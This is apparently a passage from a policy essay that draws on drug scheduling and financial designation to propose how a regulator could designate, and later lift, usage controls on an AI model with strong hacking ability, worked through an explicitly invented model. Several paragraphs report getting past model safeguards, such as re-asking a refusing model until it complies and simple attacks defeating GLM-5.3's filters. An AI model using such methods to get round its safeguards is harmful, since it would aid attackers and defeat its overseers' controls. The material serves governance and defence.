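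The ratio might also catch some ordinary kratom. In its 2016 notice, DEA put mitragynine at about 66 percent of the plant's alkaloids (its main active chemicals) and 7-OH at about 1.6 percent, a ratio of only about 41 to 1. DEA now describes the leaf's 7-OH content as small or trace, so the 2016 figure for 7-OH may be too high. Sellers will probably still need laboratory tests to be sure.

The Associated Press' *Trump officials issue a ban on synthetic kratom* (2026) reported that the order did not cover products made from the plant. DEA had 169 reports of harm from 7-OH, including 21 deaths, but had not established that 7-OH alone caused all of them. It had cited at least as many deaths in 2016. Its case was stronger this time mainly because it chose a narrower target, did not affect most kratom users and had HHS's help in setting the threshold.

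### Removing a drug from control altogether

DEA sometimes removes a drug from the schedules entirely. Naloxegol, which treats constipation caused by opioid painkillers, was in Schedule II because it is chemically related to the opium alkaloids. But naloxegol blocks opioid receptors instead of activating them, and very little of it reaches the brain. Laboratory studies and clinical trials gave no sign that it produced a high. After the manufacturer petitioned for removal and HHS recommended it, DEA decontrolled naloxegol in January 2015, four months after the FDA approved it.

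Fenfluramine had been in Schedule IV since 1973. Doctors prescribed it widely for weight loss until its makers withdrew it in 1997 because it damaged heart valves. The FDA approved a low dose in 2020 for a severe form of childhood epilepsy, and the DEA removed the drug from the schedules in December 2022. Despite years of widespread use, there was little evidence that people had abused it.

After the DEA lifted its controls on fenfluramine, which were meant to prevent abuse, the FDA continued to require heart monitoring because the drug could still harm the heart. The DEA could therefore end a designation that addressed the wrong risk without claiming that the drug was safe.

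The evidence was easier to get in these two cases than for marijuana or MDMA. In each case, a company had paid for trials, the FDA had approved a specific product, and the drug had few recreational users. Naloxegol's pharmacology also gave reason to expect that it would never have any.

### Controlling variants that nobody has tested

The government took the opposite approach with fentanyl. Chemists can modify this powerful opioid in thousands of ways, and in the 2010s traffickers kept switching to versions that were not yet illegal. In February 2018 the DEA used its emergency power to place a class of "fentanyl-related substances," defined by their chemical structure, in Schedule I. The order included chemicals that nobody had yet made.

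This stops traffickers from evading the law by slightly altering a banned molecule. If DEA has to wait for evidence about each variant, much of that evidence will be overdoses. Similar structures often have similar effects, so the presumption is reasonable as a first guess, and it resembles the reasoning that the court accepted for MDMA.

But small changes to an opioid can also make it harmless or reverse its effect. Naloxone, the standard antidote to opioid overdoses, is a close chemical relative of the painkiller oxymorphone. A class-wide ban may therefore include useless chemicals and possible medicines, and Schedule I status makes it harder for researchers to tell which are which. The ban also exposes people to severe penalties for handling a substance that may have no opioid effect.

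DEA could not make the class-wide control permanent by itself. As the Congressional Research Service explains, permanent scheduling requires findings about a substance's effects, abuse and medical value, and nobody had that information for many of the variants. Congress can schedule substances by law without such findings. It extended the temporary order several times and made the control permanent in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act.

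The expiry date did not force anyone to gather the missing evidence, because Congress could change the date. The act made it easier to register for some research on Schedule I drugs, but it does not appear to include a fast way to release a variant from Schedule I if it turns out to be harmless, which the Biden administration had proposed in 2021. That proposal would have been a sensible compromise, since it would have kept traffickers from exploiting the gap while letting officials use evidence to correct the presumption for one substance at a time.

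## A worked example: designating and reviewing an AI model

This example uses an invented AI model, Larkspur 2, and an invented regulator. The test results, dates and costs are also invented. Larkspur 2's developer keeps the weights private and plans to open the model to the public on 1 March. The regulator has to decide whether the model needs heightened usage controls, which ones, and when to lift them.

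### Screening

The developer made Larkspur 2 by giving Larkspur 1, an ordinary model already on sale, more reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Training took about 8 × 10^25 operations for the first version and slightly more for the second. Both totals are above the EU's threshold and below the July FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26, so a screen based on training compute would not distinguish the two models, although Larkspur 2 is much better at hacking.

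This happened with GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai announced in August 2026. The model has strong hacking skills and uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the work a developer does on a model after its main training run.

Compute screens will also catch a growing number of ordinary models. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Counting a model's operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should include computation from a failed training run that has to be restarted, or from learning that continues after release.

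The regulator therefore adds a second screen. Every new version from a large developer goes through a short set of hacking tests, and any version that scores much higher than its predecessor gets a closer look. Larkspur 2 meets that condition in late January.

### Eight factors

| Factor | Finding for Larkspur 2 | Counterpart in finance | Counterpart in drug law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested ability | Takes over 7 of 10 simulated company networks with safeguards off | Loose: stress tests of banks | Pharmacological effect |
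| Marginal risk | The best open-weight model takes over 2 of 10 | None | Partial: comparison with other drugs |
| Reach | 20 million expected users | Size and interconnectedness | Scope of abuse |
| Strength of safeguards | Attacks get through in 1% of attempts | Existing regulation | Partial: safety under medical supervision |
| Record of misuse | None yet | None | History and pattern of abuse |
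| Whether weights can be recalled | Yes, the developer holds every copy | None | None |
| Derivatives | A small distilled version takes over none of the 10 | Partial: supervision of the whole group | Precursors and chemical relatives |
| Cost to legitimate users | $60 million a year | Disputed: the duty to weigh costs | Partial: accepted medical use |

**Tested ability** depends heavily on how much computation the testers allow. Larkspur 2 took over three networks on a small compute budget and seven on a large one. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a similar jump for GPT-5.3 Codex, a real model. It could handle hacking tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours when given two million tokens, and about 10.5 hours when given ten million. The regulator should use the higher score, because a serious attacker can afford the larger budget. The UK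 AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85 in the institute's tests.

The tests should also measure finding a flaw separately from exploiting it. An attacker needs both skills, but the benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mostly measure exploitation.

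Assessing **marginal risk** requires comparing the model with other tools. OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, after training a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

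The regulator should compare Larkspur 2 with tools that nobody can withdraw, mainly open-weight models. This avoids the weakness in Anthropic's jailbreak scale, where equally dangerous closed models can look harmless when compared with each other. A closed rival with the same ability is a reason to review the rival too.

FSOC also considers substitutability, but for a different reason. A failed company does less damage if others can easily replace it, whereas if an attacker can easily replace a restricted AI model, the damage stays the same and the restriction achieves less.

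**Reach** is a weak factor by itself. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that some harms grow with the number of users, but that the setting in which people use a model rarely reveals enough about its risks. One capable criminal group could do more damage with Larkspur 2 than millions of ordinary users. Reach matters more for estimating the burden of controls, since every user bears part of it.

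**Safeguards** vary widely between developers. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so an outside tester should repeat the comparison. However, AISI, which has no product to sell, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

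**The record of misuse** is empty for a new model, so the regulator can learn almost nothing from it. It becomes informative after some months if developers have to report incidents, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

**Recall** has no equivalent in either older system's list of factors. The developer of Larkspur 2 holds every copy of the model, so it can tighten a filter or withdraw the model within hours. This favours a lighter control than the same test results would justify for an open-weight model.

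**Derivatives** need their own tests. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills as an example. The regulator should therefore neither assume that a small copy is harmless nor restrict it automatically. Larkspur 2's small version fails every network test, so it stays outside the designation.

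**The harm to legitimate users** includes lost security work as well as inconvenience. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Controls that deny access to such people could make attacks more likely.

The regulator should use these factors for different judgements rather than combine them into a total score. Tested ability and marginal risk show whether there is a danger that controls could reduce. If either is low, the regulator can stop there. Safeguards, recall and derivatives help it choose the controls and decide which versions they cover. Reach and cost help show whether the controls are worthwhile, and the regulator can use the record of misuse to correct its earlier judgements.

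### How soon open-weight models catch up

Controls on a closed model lose much of their value once anyone can download an equivalent. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched one from almost seven months earlier.

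In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on an index of hacking ability. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and Mythos Preview scored 165 in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated it at 93 days on 3 December, based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model. The best US open-weight model was 177 days behind. These figures compare publicly available models, so developers may have reached the same level earlier in private.

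A model can be slightly behind in general ability but far behind in the dangerous skill. Raschka put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its release. But Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent on a set of hacking tests, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. The regulator should therefore track the lag on the same tests that led to the designation.

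Most of these estimates start with a new open-weight model and find the earlier closed model it matches. The regulator instead needs to forecast when somebody will match Larkspur 2, which may take longer if Larkspur 2 is unusually far ahead. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

The evidence since then suggests that restricted release gives defenders months rather than years. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier, though GLM-5.3 is still a little behind in Barry's figures. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). For Larkspur 2, six months is a reasonable first guess for how long to keep the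 heightened controls, with an initial review after four months.

### Harm prevented and use lost

The regulator estimates that without controls, there is a 0.4 percent chance each year that somebody will use Larkspur 2 to cause an attack costing $50 billion. Stricter classifiers, monitoring and identity checks would cut the chance to 0.2 percent:

$50 billion × (0.4% − 0.2%) = $100 million a year

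This is the expected saving, which is an average over many imagined years, almost all of them without an attack. The controls cost legitimate users $60 million a year in lost use, so their net benefit is $40 million a year.

Suppose equivalent tools then spread, and the controls prevent only a quarter as much harm. They now lower the yearly chance by 0.05 percentage points:

$50 billion × 0.05% = $25 million a year

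If the controls still cost $60 million a year, they cost $35 million more than they save, and the regulator should relax them, though it doesn't have to drop them all. Monitoring alone would still be worth keeping if it cost $10 million a year and preserved $15 million of the saving.

The 0.4 percent estimate is the weakest number. *Dark Speculation* (2025), one of several recent attempts to put such estimates on a firmer basis, argues that nobody can judge what a precaution is worth unless the catastrophe scenario includes a step at which somebody could intervene. For Larkspur 2, that means writing out the attack from the first request to the damage, and marking where an identity check or a blocked answer would stop it.

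*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how a panel could then supply the numbers. Each expert gives an estimate and a range, the group discusses them, and everyone can revise their answers before the organisers combine them. Experienced forecasters question the reasoning behind the estimates, because specialists in hacking may have little practice with probabilities.

Such panels may agree on one part of an estimate and disagree on another. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels of AI models with human cybersecurity experts. The AI panels' probability estimates were close to the human medians, but their estimates of the number of attackers and how often each would attempt an attack differed.

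That disagreement could decide the case. If each serious attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of success, 40 attempts a year give about a 0.4 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The table shows what happens with fewer or more attempts. In each row, the controls halve the chance of an attack at first, then prevent a quarter as much harm as they did at first once equivalent tools spread.

| Attempts a year | Yearly chance without controls | Saving at first | Saving after equivalents spread |
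|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | $25 million | $6 million |
| 40 | 0.4% | $100 million | $25 million |
| 120 | 1.2% | $300 million | $75 million |

The controls were never worth $60 million if there are 10 attempts, but with 120 they are still worth it after equivalent models have spread. The controls break even at a yearly chance of 0.24 percent at first and 0.96 percent later, both well within the range on which reasonable experts could disagree.

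The result also depends on how the regulator combines the estimates. If nine of ten experts say 0.1 percent and one says 5 percent, the controls fail the test using the median of 0.1 percent but easily pass using the average of 0.59 percent. The average is the right figure for an expected saving if all ten experts deserve equal weight, but here the result depends on one person's estimate. The regulator should disclose this and examine that expert's reasons especially closely.

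Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that anyone can assign reliable probabilities to many AI risks, or even list them all. They also warn that imagining a horrific outcome doesn't by itself justify the most restrictive response. The calculation is still useful for finding out which assumptions matter. If the plausible range includes the break-even point, the regulator should say so, choose controls it can easily reverse and set an early review. MetLife's case shows that an agency can get into trouble by ignoring costs altogether.

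### From emergency order to de-designation

The regulator doesn't have time for a full inquiry before 1 March, so on 10 February it issues an emergency order that expires after 30 days and covers only the advanced hacking functions. The developer can open Larkspur 2 to the public on schedule, but must limit those functions to verified defenders.

The order comes with written reasons that address all eight factors. Anything that would help an attacker, such as an unrepaired flaw or a working jailbreak, goes into a protected annex. The developer's security staff can read the annex so they can respond to the evidence in it. The public version includes the test scores, the comparison models, the cost estimate and the conditions for ending the controls.

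The developer replies by 24 February. It argues that the ten networks had no security team watching for intruders, which is also true of AISI's simulations, and that the real chance of harm is therefore lower. Defenders who would lose access can also submit evidence, since the developer may not accurately describe how losing it would affect them.

An independent reviewer, who took no part in the tests or the order, then reads the whole file, including the annex. The reviewer can ask for a test to be repeated and publishes an opinion by 5 March. The reviewer accepts part of the developer's argument but finds that the saving would still exceed the cost. The regulator designates Larkspur 2 on 12 March, when the emergency order expires and the controls would otherwise have ended.

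The designation lasts a year at most, with a review every four months. McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or update entries in a model registry twice a year, but an open-weight equivalent could appear between two such dates. The regulator also has to start an early review, and finish it within 30 days, if:

- an open-weight model comes close to Larkspur 2 on the same tests;
- the developer updates the model or weakens its safeguards;
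- somebody uses the model in a serious attack, or testers find a severe jailbreak, judged on criteria like those Anthropic and CNAS proposed;
- new tests show that the original score was badly wrong.

The designation itself should list the triggers, so that the regulator can act on them immediately. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, changing a US regulation through the normal process takes several months to several years.

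Missed deadlines need consequences. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. To keep either side from gaining by doing nothing, the controls on Larkspur 2 lapse if the regulator skips a review, but the review deadline is put on hold if the developer withholds test results the regulator needs.

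At the first review, in July, the regulator finds no close competitor and keeps the controls. On 20 September, an open-weight model takes over six of the ten networks, which triggers an early review. The regulator estimates that the controls now prevent a quarter as much harm as before. By 20 October it has ended the identity checks and loosened the classifiers, leaving only monitoring. In February it finds that most attackers have moved to the open-weight model, so monitoring now saves only $4 million. Because monitoring costs $10 million, the regulator removes the designation.

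GE Capital lost its designation after it had become less dangerous. Larkspur 2 is still as good at hacking as before, and the world is probably less safe because more people now have that ability. When the regulator ends the designation, it should explain that the ability has spread, so that nobody takes the decision to mean the model is safe. Any money and attention it saves would be better spent on helping organisations repair their software.

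### Where the comparisons with finance and drugs fail

Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators can combine the experience of thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule. An AI model, however, may be changed by its developer within weeks, and customers can add tools or connect several models. The regulator may therefore learn little about the version of Larkspur 2 on sale in June from incident reports made in April. Each designation has to specify which changes it covers and require new tests when the model changes materially.

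Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target of regulation instead, as financial law often does. A large developer, identified for example by its yearly spending on AI research, would have duties across all its models. This approach suits testing, security and incident reporting, because those duties wouldn't lapse whenever the developer released a new version. But it doesn't settle who may use Larkspur 2 to attack a network, and restricting all of a company's models because of one would take far too much away from users. A regulator could put the general duties on the company and apply usage controls only to particular abilities.

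Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. If Larkspur 2's classifiers stop 99 percent of attacks and an update lowers that to 97 percent, three times as many get through. A single new jailbreak could let through even more overnight. Drug law offers little guidance here because drugs don't have safeguards that a software update can weaken. The regulator needs its own set of attacks, including some the developer hasn't seen, to repeat after every change.

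Financial regulators have far more information than AI testers. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and track hundreds of figures for each large bank every quarter. Stress tests still failed before the 2008 crisis because nobody had tested a steep enough fall in house prices. AI testers have less access and experience, and could overlook an equally important scenario.

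If testers underestimate Larkspur 2's capabilities, the regulator may leave a dangerous model uncontrolled, while underestimating its open-weight rivals may lead the regulator to keep the controls after they have stopped being useful. AISI believes its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it didn't tune its methods to draw out their full capabilities. The regulator should put the same effort and budget into testing both kinds of model.

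The comparison fails most seriously for published weights. Financial regulators can supervise a company after it gets into difficulty, and drug agencies can stop legal sales and seize supplies, but nobody has comparable powers over weights once they are published. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

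Without controls, Larkspur 2 causes an extra expected loss of $100 million a year. If the developer wrongly opens the hosted version to everyone and corrects the error after a month, the loss is about $8 million. If it wrongly publishes the weights six months before an equivalent model would have appeared, the loss is at least $50 million, and reversing the decision would not reduce it. The regulator would therefore have to finish its main review of an open-weight model before release. Offering hosted access first would let testers and defenders examine the model while the developer could still withdraw it.
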